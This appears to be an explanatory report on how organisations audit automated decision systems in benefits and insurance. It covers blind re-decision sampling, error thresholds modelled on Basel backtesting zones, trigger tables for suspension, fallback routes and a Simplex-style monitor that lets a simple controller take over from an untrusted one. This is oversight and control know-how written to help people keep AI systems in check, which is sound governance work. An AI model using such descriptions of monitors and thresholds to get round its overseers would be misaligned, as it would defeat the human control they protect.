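In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company denies both the 90% and the 0.2% allegations. It says the reversal figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans.

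The court may never have to decide what the error rate is. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs argue that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If software made them instead, that could be a breach even if the decisions were good.

The evidence available to the plaintiffs reflects this narrower question. On 9 March, a magistrate judge required the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). She did not require it to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, and she left the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later.

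The magistrate judge also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong, and the company changed its contractor at the same time as its software.

In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. It also set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. These dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law's list of filings includes several later scheduling orders. As of 18 September 2026, the list showed no ruling on certification.

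Independent physicians could review patient records for a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, and decide whether care was necessary in each case. This would give an estimate of how often refusals are wrong, which the 90% figure does not. The physicians should not see the tool's prediction or the company's decision during the review.

### Blind re-decision

Reviewers who can see the AI's answer may accept it too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

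Officials may behave differently from radiologists. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against a special trust in machines, but it doesn't show that people judge independently after seeing a recommendation. An agency should therefore hide earlier human recommendations from its reviewers as well.

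Both studies were experiments with artificial tasks, and neither tested reviewers of benefit decisions. They also predate today's systems, which can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

Employers can encourage deference too. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that naviHealth set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected, and disciplined staff who deviated from them. The company denies this. If an employer did impose such a target, its staff's agreement with the tool would not be evidence that the tool was accurate.

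Deference can make a bad system look acceptable. Suppose the agency's 500 sampled decisions contain 30 errors, but reviewers who see the system's answers overlook half of them. They would report 15 errors, or 3%, with an interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. The agency would conclude that the system was within its tolerance, and a larger sample would make it more confident in the wrong result.

In a blind re-decision, reviewers decide the case again without access to the AI's answer. Someone outside the review team first removes the decision letter, the score, any summary the AI wrote and any notes that reveal the result. The reviewers then treat the case as a new claim and decide it on the evidence available on the original date. Another member of staff compares their answers with the system's.

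A disagreement between the reviewer and the AI doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, because reviewers also make mistakes. If the system's true error rate were 3%, and reviewers caught every error but wrongly rejected 3% of its correct decisions, they would report an error rate of almost 6%. A second, more experienced reviewer should therefore settle each disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. The agency should also check some cases in which the reviewer and the system agreed, since a misleading document can fool both.

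The AI's influence is harder to hide when it has shaped the file. If a language model chose which medical records to include, a reviewer who reads only those records is still partly relying on the model. The reviewer needs the full original records, even if they take longer than half an hour to read. If the AI only selects cases for staff to examine, as at New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, reviewers need a mix of flagged and unflagged files with the flags removed. Otherwise they can't find the cases that the tool missed.

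### Error rates for different groups

A system can be within its tolerance overall and still fail a particular group. Suppose 50 claimants in the agency's sample of 500 submitted documents in a foreign language, and the system decided eight of their cases wrongly. Their error rate is 16%, compared with 4.9% for everyone else. The interval for the smaller group is about 8% to 29%, so the agency can't say precisely how bad the problem is, but it has good reason to look at those cases first.

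The agency can get a better estimate by drawing extra cases from that group. It must then give those cases less weight when it calculates the overall rate, because they make up a larger share of the sample than of the claims. It should also choose most of the groups before looking at the results. Comparing dozens of groups will probably turn up one with a high error rate by chance, and a fresh sample is the best way to check whether the difference is real.

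Refusal rates are easier to obtain than error rates, but they don't show how many decisions were wrong. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from other patients. The gap could mean that insurers wrongly refused many nursing-home residents, or that more of those residents didn't meet the criteria for skilled care. HHS OIG asked the agency that runs Medicare to find out why the rates differed. Reviewers have to read the files in both groups to do that.

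### Comparing the system with people

A system's 6% error rate may exceed the agency's tolerance and still be lower than its caseworkers' rate. The agency can't establish this by comparing the system's current error rate with an old figure for staff, because the system and the staff may have decided different kinds of claims. At the Veterans Benefits Administration, for example, staff could make more mistakes than the software only because they handle the harder claims.

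A fair comparison between the system and caseworkers uses the same cases. The agency could give its 500 sampled files to ordinary caseworkers, who would spend the usual half hour on each without seeing the system's answer. A senior panel could then establish the right answers. It should not know which answers came from caseworkers and which from the system, and it should have more time than the caseworkers so that it can catch their mistakes as well as the system's.

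Suppose that the panel finds 30 errors by the system (6%) and 40 by the caseworkers (8%). Both were wrong in 12 cases, the system alone in 18, and the caseworkers alone in 28. Only the 46 cases in which just one was wrong help to show which is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the agency couldn't be confident that the system was better.

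Individual cases can be informative even when the totals are not. If caseworkers had decided all 500 claims, 18 people would have received a correct decision instead of a wrong one, and 28 a wrong decision instead of a correct one. Another 12 would have received a wrong decision either way.

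## Criteria for restricting, suspending or withdrawing the system

If caseworkers make more errors than the system on the same files, as in the invented comparison above, switching the system off would lead to more wrong decisions, which is a good reason to tolerate a 6% error rate for a while. A lower error rate would not justify keeping a system that counts an exempt disability allowance as income, because the agency has no power to apply such a rule, whether through software or staff.

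An organisation needs both absolute criteria, which apply however poor the alternative is, and comparative criteria, which depend on what would replace the system.

### Absolute criteria

Unlawful decisions are the clearest case, since one confirmed example of an unlawful rule is enough to act on. If the agency can identify every claim that includes the allowance, it can send those claims to caseworkers and let the system decide the rest. Otherwise, it has to suspend the system.

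The defective paperwork at the Veterans Benefits Administration shows why "unlawful" needs a careful definition. If any legal defect had been enough to stop the system, bereaved families would have been left waiting for payments that were mostly correct. An organisation can avoid this by separating faults that change what people receive, or stop them from challenging a decision, from faults that a corrected letter would fix. It should agree this distinction with its lawyers before any review.

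Severe and irreversible harm also calls for an absolute criterion. The agency can pay arrears to a claimant it wrongly refused, but it can't undo an eviction. Waiting for statistical confidence that the system was causing evictions would mean letting more people lose their homes first.

A clean sample offers less reassurance here than it seems to. If reviewers check 500 decisions and find no case of severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which at 10,000 claims a week would mean 60 people every week. (A common shortcut for this upper limit, at 95% confidence, is to divide three by the number of cases checked.)

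One credible case of the system contributing to a disaster should trigger a suspension and an investigation, but the agency should withdraw the system permanently only if it cannot prevent a repeat. Any process that decides 10,000 claims a week, including one run entirely by people, will eventually contribute to a disaster. If a single disaster required permanent withdrawal, the agency would soon have to abandon any process it adopted. The suspension should be as narrow as the facts allow. If the harm came from refusals, the agency can stop automated refusals and keep paying the people whose claims the system grants.

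The remaining absolute criterion is that nobody can check the decisions. The supplier may not keep the data the system used, or the agency may have no staff left who can work out the right answer. In either case, the agency can't tell whether the system meets any of the other criteria.

Ordinary risk scoring is poorly suited to these criteria because it can rank an unlikely catastrophe below a less serious but more likely risk. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. A catastrophic risk with a likelihood below 5% scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a risk with an impact of 2 and a likelihood between 20% and 50% scores 2 × 3 = 6. Teams may add weights, which can reduce the problem, but a separate list of conditions that always stop the system is simpler.

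Likelihood is also ambiguous for a system that makes many decisions. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 is unlikely to affect any given claimant, but it would occur about ten times a week at the invented agency, so a team could defend a likelihood score of either 1 or 5.

The toolkit is more useful on who should set the limits. It recommends measurable levels of "risk appetite", ideally approved by the department's board, and calls setting them the hardest part of managing risk. It also recommends planning how to respond when a risk materialises, which it says people often overlook.

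### Comparing the costs

When no absolute criterion applies, the agency can compare the system with the alternative by estimating the expected cost of each decision:

expected cost per case = error rate × cost of an error + weeks waited × cost of a week + processing cost

Suppose the system errs in 6% of cases and costs $1 per case to run. Caseworkers err in 4% of cases, fewer than in the earlier comparison, and their time costs $20 per case. An error costs $2,000 on average, and each week of waiting costs $10.

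The system then costs 0.06 × $2,000 + $1 = $121 per case, with no wait. Caseworkers cost 0.04 × $2,000 + $20 = $100 per case, plus $10 for each week a claimant waits. Caseworkers are the better choice if they add less than 2.1 weeks to the wait. The agency's sixty caseworkers can decide only 3,600 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each week, so the wait would soon exceed 2.1 weeks if they handled every claim.

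The break-even wait is sensitive to the caseworkers' error rate and the cost of an error. If caseworkers erred in 5% of cases, it would fall from 2.1 weeks to less than a day. At 8%, the rate in the earlier comparison, caseworkers would cost $180 per case, and the system would be cheaper even if nobody had to wait. If an error cost $5,000 instead of $2,000, caseworkers with a 4% error rate would remain the better choice for waits of up to 8.1 weeks.

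Sampling error matters just as much. If the system's error rate is 4.2%, the low end of the interval, it costs $85 per case, less than the caseworkers. If the rate is 8.4%, the high end, it costs $169 per case, and the break-even wait is 6.9 weeks. The agency should repeat the calculation across the whole interval before relying on the answer. If the conclusion changes within the interval, the agency needs a larger sample.

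### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds costs that fall on different people. If every error is a wrong refusal, claimants bear the cost of errors and waiting, and the agency pays for processing. Claimants then lose $120 per case with the system and $80 plus $10 per week of waiting with caseworkers, so they do better with caseworkers if the wait is less than four weeks. The agency pays $1 per case with the system and $20 with caseworkers, so the system is always cheaper for the agency. Anyone using the formula should show both sets of costs next to the total.

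Averages can also hide who gets the wrong decisions. In the agency's sample, the system was wrong in 16% of cases with foreign-language documents and 4.9% of the others. It costs $321 per case for the first group and about $99 for the second. If caseworkers cost $100 per case in both groups, moving ordinary claims to them would gain almost nothing. For claimants with foreign-language documents, caseworkers would be better even if they added 22 weeks to the wait. The sensible response is to restrict the system to ordinary claims rather than replace it for everyone, even though its average cost of $121 per case is higher than that of caseworkers.

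This assumes that caseworkers are equally accurate in both groups, which the agency would have to check. Caseworkers who also cannot read the documents might do no better than the system.

Using $2,000 for every error is another simplification. After a wrong refusal, a claimant with savings may lose a few hours to paperwork, while someone without savings may lose her home. Wrong grants cost public money, and claimants may later have to repay it. The agency should estimate these harms separately where it can.

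The formula also treats each error as a separate event. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a claimant and she reapplies, another caseworker may well decide correctly, but software with a consistent fault will refuse her every time. Two processes with the same error rate can therefore cause different amounts of harm.

Some harms are hard to put in dollars, such as the loss of an explanation that a claimant can understand. The formula works best for ruling out bad options and finding out which assumption matters most.

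### Thresholds fixed in advance: banks' trading models

Banking rules set precise numerical limits for removing models that forecast trading losses, a kind of limit that the laws and guidance on AI lack. These are statistical models that make no decisions about individuals.

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. A bank can calculate how much it needs with a standardised approach, which regulators specify, or with its own internal model if its supervisor approves. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the global standard, which national regulators put into law.

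Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank tests its model every trading day. The model produces a value-at-risk figure, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

The bank counts exceptions in two ways, once using its actual losses and once using the losses it would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The higher count decides the result. A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate one of the figures. An AI reviewer could likewise count a file as an error when missing records make it impossible to check. If 10 of the agency's 500 files couldn't be checked, in addition to the 30 known errors, the count would be 40, or 8%. This would give managers a good reason to keep proper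 records.

The number of exceptions places the bank in one of three zones. With zero to four, it is in the green zone, and the supervisor normally does nothing. With five to nine, it is in the amber zone, and the supervisor raises the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement from 1.50 to between 1.70 and 1.92. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the supervisor must raise the multiplier to 2.00 or may forbid the bank to use the model.

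Three zones are necessary because one threshold cannot separate good models from bad ones reliably. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities, assuming that each day is independent of the others:

| True share of days with an exception | Chance of a green result | Chance of a red result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 3% |
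| 3% | 13% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 81% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about 11% of accurate models and accept 44% of models with twice the proper rate of exceptions. If they waited for ten exceptions, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept 78% of models with three times the proper rate. The Basel Committee decided against a single threshold for this reason. In its amber zone, where the evidence is ambiguous, the bank can provide more information before the supervisor takes further action.

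The amber surcharge is also meant to compensate for the suspected fault while the bank keeps using the model. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of outcomes instead of 99%, and the Committee chose the multipliers so that the extra capital would roughly close that gap.

The Basel Committee's earlier *Application guidance* concluded that a clear framework, though "limited and imperfect", was preferable to a "purely judgmental standard" when it considered whether expert judgement should replace such a blunt count. That argument is at least as strong for AI systems, because when an organisation sets no threshold in advance, the people who bought the system often end up judging whether its errors are acceptable.

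### Tests for individual trading desks

The Basel standard also tests each trading desk separately, so a bank's permission to use its model can be restricted to the desks that pass.

A desk fails the backtest if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year against the 99% measure, or more than 30 against the looser 97.5% measure. The bank must then use the standardised approach for everything the desk holds. An accurate model would produce about 2.5 exceptions a year against the 99% measure and about 6 against the 97.5% measure.

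A second test, called profit and loss attribution, checks whether the risk model values the desk's positions the same way as the bank's pricing systems. It uses two measures to compare two series of daily profits and losses over 250 days. The Spearman correlation shows whether the two series rank the days in a similar order from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

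A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and must use the standardised approach, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. A desk in the amber zone keeps its model but needs more capital. To regain its model, a desk in the red zone must reach the green zone and also meet the backtesting limits over the past 12 months. A correlation of 0.75 is therefore enough to keep a model but not to regain one, which prevents desks from switching between approaches every few months.

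The bank can't use internal models for any desk if those that pass both tests account for less than 10% of its capital requirement for market risk.

The most useful feature of the Basel market risk rules for an AI user may be the fallback. Under the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application of market risk*, a bank that uses an internal model for any desk must also calculate the standardised requirement for every desk. One stated purpose is to show what the fallback requirement would be if a desk failed. The Committee requires banks to calculate and report the standardised requirement every month, so when a desk fails, the bank already has the replacement figure and the staff and software to produce it.

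A benefits agency could do something similar by having caseworkers decide a random share of new claims each week without the system. This costs far more than running a second calculation, which may be why few AI rules require it.

### How far the rules apply in 2026

The Basel rules are a good model in principle, but regulators have struggled to implement them. The Committee first set an effective date of January 2022, then postponed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have implemented the rules. The UK expects to apply the standardised approach from 2027 and the internal models from 2028.

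US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), the proposal would make the standardised approach the default and allow internal models only for approved desks that pass quarterly tests. ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade association, was still asking for changes ahead of a final rule at the end of July.

The European Union has postponed the rules twice and now plans to weaken the attribution test. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), banks would still carry out the test, but failing it would not directly affect their capital requirements. The change would last for three years from 1 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, unless the European Parliament or the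 Council objects.

The Commission gives two reasons. First, several desks have had difficulty passing the test, and their failures may not reflect faults in their models. Second, other jurisdictions have also made the test non-binding, at least temporarily, and the Commission does not want to put European banks at a disadvantage. The second reason would apply even if the test worked perfectly.

The relief may not have achieved much. In *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, Bautzer (2026) reported in October that it had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models. The Commission was still preparing permanent reforms in December, when Wilkes (2026) reported on them in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

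An organisation that uses AI should try out its tests before making them binding, because a threshold that many sound systems fail will not last. It should also decide who may change a threshold, and require that person to publish the reason. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the organisation changed the threshold to fix a flawed test or to keep a bad system in use.

### Applying the zones to an AI system

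The agency can build similar zones for its monthly sample of 500 decisions, in which it would expect 25 errors at its 5% tolerance. The Basel Committee starts the amber zone at the lowest count that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding, and the red zone where that chance reaches 99.99%. For the agency, amber would start at 33 errors and red at 45. The 30 errors that reviewers found would fall in the green zone.

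A red threshold of 45 errors is lenient. A system with a true error rate of 8% would stay out of the red zone about 77% of the time, while making 300 more wrong decisions a week than a system at 5%. If the agency lowered the threshold to 38 errors, it would catch such a system in about 65% of samples. A system with an error rate of exactly 5% would still reach 38 errors less than 1% of the time.

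The right choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The agency can tolerate more false alarms if each one leads to a short restriction that caseworkers can handle than if each one stops 10,000 decisions a week.

False alarms also accumulate. A system at exactly 5% has about a 7% chance of an amber result in any one month, but more than a 50% chance of at least one in a year. An amber result should therefore lead to a second sample before any drastic action.

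The comparison with banks has important limits. A bank learns its actual profit or loss every evening at almost no extra cost, and nobody can seriously dispute the figure. The agency has to pay reviewers to check whether each decision was right, and they may disagree. A bank also bears much of the cost of a bad result through its capital requirement, whereas most of the harm from a bad agency decision falls on claimants.

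Organisations without rules for their sector can draw on banking practice. NIST suggests that they base their response plans on strategies such as model risk management, and lists the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on that subject among its references. It also recommends that they preserve evidence and look for the root cause whenever they bypass or deactivate a system.

### Deciding in advance when the system should step aside

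Besides sampling a system's performance across many cases, an organisation can remove the system from individual cases before it makes a mistake. Under algorithmic resignation, the proposal mentioned earlier, the organisation withholds an AI's output in situations it defines in advance.

Bhatt and Sargeant consider the person using the system, as well as the system's own uncertainty and the legal setting. A junior doctor may benefit more from an AI's suggestion than a senior one, so a hospital could give them different access. But an experienced doctor can be overconfident, and then seeing the AI's prediction might help, so expertise alone isn't enough to decide who should have access. Bhatt and Sargeant add that treating colleagues differently may raise concerns about unequal treatment, in which case warning users may be more suitable than blocking them.

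The simplest version for the agency is to send caseworkers the claims on which the system's confidence is lowest, say 1,500 a week. At a 6% error rate, the system makes 600 errors a week. If 360 of them are among those 1,500 claims, 240 remain among the other 8,500, and the error rate on the claims the system still decides falls to 2.8%. But if the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 1,500 claims will contain only about 90 errors, and the error rate on the rest will stay at 6%.

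The method therefore works only if the system tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. Bhatt and Sargeant acknowledge this by describing its use with "well-calibrated" systems. The agency can test whether its system meets this condition by comparing the confidence scores in its sample with the reviewers' findings. Confidence scores will not reveal an unlawful rule, because the system can apply one with complete confidence.

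The caseworkers' errors count too. The claims the system is uncertain about are probably also hard for people, so the agency shouldn't assume that its staff will keep to their usual 4% error rate on them.

Incentives are another weakness. Bhatt and Sargeant point out that managers and employees may want to use AI more or less than is good for the organisation. A manager with a growing queue could lower the confidence threshold at which the system decides claims by itself. The queue would shrink at once, but the errors would become visible only later. The agency should therefore treat a change to this threshold like a change to its tolerance, and require approval from someone who is not responsible for the queue.

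If the system's refusals were poor, the agency might send only proposed refusals to caseworkers, but they would then know that the system had proposed refusing every claim they received. The agency could hide this by mixing in 500 claims a week that the system would have granted. That would take another 250 hours but would also let the agency check the system's grants regularly.

### A model trigger table

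The table below combines these criteria for the invented agency. The thresholds are examples, and another organisation would need its own. The deadlines run from the day reviewers report the result. They are short because, at a 6% error rate, the system makes 600 wrong decisions in each week the agency spends discussing what to do.

| Measure | Threshold | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | One confirmed case that changes what a claimant receives or prevents a challenge | Send affected claims to caseworkers; suspend the system if staff cannot identify them | Same day |
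| Severe, irreversible harm | One credible case | Suspend that type of decision and investigate | Same day |
| Ability to check decisions | Reviewers cannot establish the right answer in more than 5% of sampled files | Count those files as errors; suspend the system if the agency cannot restore the records or expertise | 10 working days |
| Errors in a monthly blind sample of 500 | 33 to 37 | Draw a second sample of 500 and look for the cause | 2 weeks |
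| Errors in a monthly blind sample of 500 | 38 or more | Restrict the system to claim types within tolerance; suspend it if there are none | 3 working days |
| Wrong refusals, as a share of refusals sampled | Lower end of the 95% interval above 10% | Send all proposed refusals to caseworkers, mixed with some proposed grants | 3 working days |
| Error rate for a group chosen in advance | Lower end of the 95% interval above 5% | Send the group's claims to caseworkers and check a fresh sample | 1 week |
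| Cost compared with caseworkers on the same files | Caseworkers cheaper across the plausible range of error rates, including the wait | Move claims to caseworkers until the wait reaches the break-even point | 1 month |
| Progress of a repair during suspension | Six months without meeting the written conditions for return | Withdraw the system | Next board meeting |

If more than one row applies, the agency should follow the stricter response.

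Given the results described so far, the agency would keep the system for most claims, because its 30 errors in 500 are below the amber threshold. But the interval for wrong refusals starts at about 18%, so every proposed refusal would go to a caseworker within three working days. Claims with foreign-language documents would follow within a week, because their interval starts at about 8%. Handling these claims and the 500 proposed grants in the mix would take at most 1,500 of the caseworkers' 1,800 hours a week.

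## Designing another route to the same decision

The agency can meet the deadlines in its trigger table only if it has already chosen a replacement for the system and checked that the replacement makes acceptable decisions.

The agency can compare the options using six tests. It needs legal authority to decide claims by the new route. The route should be independent of the fault, so that it doesn't repeat the same error. The agency should have evidence of the route's accuracy. The route must be fast enough for the people waiting. Its decisions should be consistent with those the agency has already issued, unless the agency can explain the difference. Finally, the route should put little burden on claimants, for instance by not making them apply again.

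The table gives the usual results for a benefits agency.

| Route | Legal authority | Independence from the fault | Evidence of accuracy | Speed | Consistency with earlier decisions | Burden on the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human decision | Usually clear | Good if staff use the original documents | Needs a blind sample of staff decisions | Slow | Varies between caseworkers | Low, unless staff request documents again |
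| Published checklist | Doubtful where the law requires judgement | Good against model errors, poor against a wrong rule | Easy to test on old files | Fast | High | Low |
| Simpler model | Same limits as for the AI | Poor if it learned from the same past decisions | Easy to test and inspect | Fast | Moderate | Low, but a score can be hard to contest |
| Rollback | Existing approval, if the law is unchanged | Good only if an update caused the fault | Old test results | Very fast | High with decisions before the update | Low |
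| Different supplier's model | Needs a new assessment and contract | Uncertain | Needs a test on the agency's own files | Slow without a contract in place | Unknown | Low |
| Provisional payment | Needs a power to pay before deciding | High, because it doesn't judge the claim | None, because it isn't a decision | Immediate | Staff may have to reverse it | Low at first, with possible debt later |

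### A fresh human decision

A fresh human decision suits refusals, cases that require judgement and any case in which a review has already found an error. Many people also ask for one. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arkansas introduced an algorithm that cut the hours of home care for many disabled people. One of them asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessment. Nobody at the state could explain why this person's hours had fallen. Arkansas abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a state court invalidated it.

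Caseworkers can still repeat the system's mistakes. In the invented comparison on 500 files, they were also wrong on 12 of the 30 files that the system got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to the system's, both would have been wrong on only two or three files.

This is shared failure, an error the fallback repeats because it uses the same data, rules or kind of model as the system it replaces. The likely causes here are misleading documents and a manual that both the caseworkers and the system's designers followed. To correct more than 18 of the 30 errors, the agency would have to change the process, for example by telephoning claimants or asking their employers to confirm wages.

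### Checklists and simpler models

A published rule or checklist suits decisions that depend on a few facts in reliable records, such as a claimant's age, address and income. The agency could list eight conditions, grant every claim that meets them all and send the rest to caseworkers. The checklist should not refuse anyone, because a claimant who misses one condition may qualify under an exception. The software at the Veterans Benefits Administration works this way and has produced defective letters, so even a process that only grants claims needs checking.

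If the agency publishes its list of conditions, claimants' advisers can spot an unlawful one before it affects thousands of people. But dishonest applicants can also learn what to write, so the conditions should rely on records that applicants can't easily change, such as tax data.

A checklist works badly where the law requires judgement. Under English administrative law, for instance, a public body acts unlawfully if it follows a policy so rigidly that it won't consider an individual's circumstances.

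If an AI model misreads payslips, a checklist avoids its errors only if the wage figure comes from another source. If the model still fills in the figure, the same claimants will get the same wrong answers. Similarly, if the agency's manual wrongly counts a disability allowance as income, a checklist based on the manual will repeat the mistake.

A simpler statistical model, such as a scorecard that adds points for five or six characteristics, is more useful where no legal rule gives the answer, for example in choosing which claims staff should examine first. Reviewers can read every weight in a scorecard, which makes some faults easy to find. But if the agency trains the scorecard on past decisions in which staff treated people with foreign payslips badly, it will probably disadvantage them too. A scorecard that refuses claims is still an automated system, so claimants keep whatever rights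 they had to a human decision.

### Rollback

Rollback is the fastest route when an update caused the fault, and the agency should return to the last version that passed a blind sample. Digital Transformation Agency guidance recommends health checks and automated probes before a department sends cases to a new version, but a version can pass these checks and still wrongly refuse people.

The older version may also be out of date. If the income limit rose in April, a version from March will refuse people who now qualify.

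Faulty data can also survive the rollback. If the new version misread wages and saved the wrong figures in claimants' records, the old version would read those figures and refuse the same people. Under the Australian guidance, a rollback strategy should limit data corruption. For the agency, that means keeping the original documents and marking every figure the faulty version wrote.

### A different supplier's model

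A second model bought from another company may not give an independent answer, because large language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, run by HuggingFace, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

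Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

These percentages measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer in cases where both were wrong. When the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", two models that are both wrong always agree. The agency instead needs to know what share of its system's errors the second model also makes, and it can only find out by running that model on its own files.

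Suppose the second model is wrong in 25 of the agency's 500 files, including 20 of the 30 that the system got wrong. It would be a better choice for new claims than the system, with 30 errors, or the caseworkers, with 40. But it would be a poor choice for appeals, because it would correct only 10 of the system's 30 errors, while caseworkers would correct 18. The agency could therefore sensibly use the second model for new claims and caseworkers for appeals.

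A job applicant can meet the same problem across several employers. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, in which case the models' agreement was correct. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't assume that another employer's model will rate her fairly.

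Shared errors also make a second model less reliable as a checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Sometimes the models agree because the human is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its test had apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and in six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one right answer. The key was right for most of the 160, but if two models agree with each other and disagree with a caseworker about a claim, the agency should check the caseworker's reasoning too.

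More recent research suggests a way to look for models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, put 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models, 50 times each, and used a compression program to compare their answers. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

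distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

When two texts share many patterns, adding the second hardly increases the compressed size, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then repeated the measurement on scrambled text so they could remove differences that came only from how often each character appeared.

They compared these distances with the models' errors on ten sets of test questions. The average score for shared errors beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the most different. The score barely differed between pairs whose answers had similar meanings (0.141) and pairs whose answers did not (0.139).

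The correlation was weak, at about −0.22 after allowing for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, and even the most different pairs of models shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a combined system. The agency could still use the method to draw up a shortlist of suppliers before it tests their models on its own claims.

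### Paying until a person decides

A provisional default determines what happens to someone while she waits for a decision. Until a caseworker decides, the agency could keep paying a claimant whose benefit the system recommends stopping, or start paying a new claimant whose application the system recommends refusing. This works well with human decisions because it reduces the harm caused by delay. It isn't a fallback route by itself, since the agency still owes the claimant a decision.

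Courts have sometimes required such a default. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend that requirement to disability benefits. An agency therefore has to check the rules for each benefit, and it may need a new legal power to pay people who have never qualified.

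The cost depends on how many of the proposed refusals are wrong. Suppose the benefit is worth $150 a week and caseworkers need two weeks to reach a decision. In one week the system proposes to refuse 1,500 people, and paying them all for those two weeks would cost $450,000. If 27% of the refusals are wrong, as in the agency's sample, about 400 people would get $120,000 that the agency owes them, and the other 1,100 would get $330,000 to which they aren't entitled.

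If the agency later demands provisional payments back, it puts people with little income into debt because its own system was unreliable. It should recover the payments only from claimants who gave false information, and say so when the payments start.

Grades and job applications have no obvious equivalent, because nobody can provisionally hold a job. An employer could instead interview everyone its system would have narrowly rejected. Banks face a harder choice when a system flags a payment as possible fraud, because holding the payment may leave a tenant's rent unpaid and releasing it may send the money to a thief.

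### The Simplex design

Control engineers have a well-developed method for using a system they don't fully trust. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller with a simple one that can take over at any moment. A common demonstration uses a cart that moves back and forth to balance an upright pole.

The complex controller normally drives the cart. It may be a neural network that balances the pole smoothly and saves energy, but nobody has proved that it will never let the pole fall.

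The simple controller is clumsier, but engineers can prove what it does. The state x consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Engineers find a function V(x) that never increases while the simple controller is driving, and a limit c such that the pole is up and the cart is on its track whenever V(x) ≤ c. If the simple controller takes over while V(x) ≤ c, V(x) never exceeds c, so the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track.

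A monitor measures the state many times a second and predicts where the complex controller's next command would take it. If the predicted V(x) is no more than c, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The complex controller can return when V(x) has fallen well below c.

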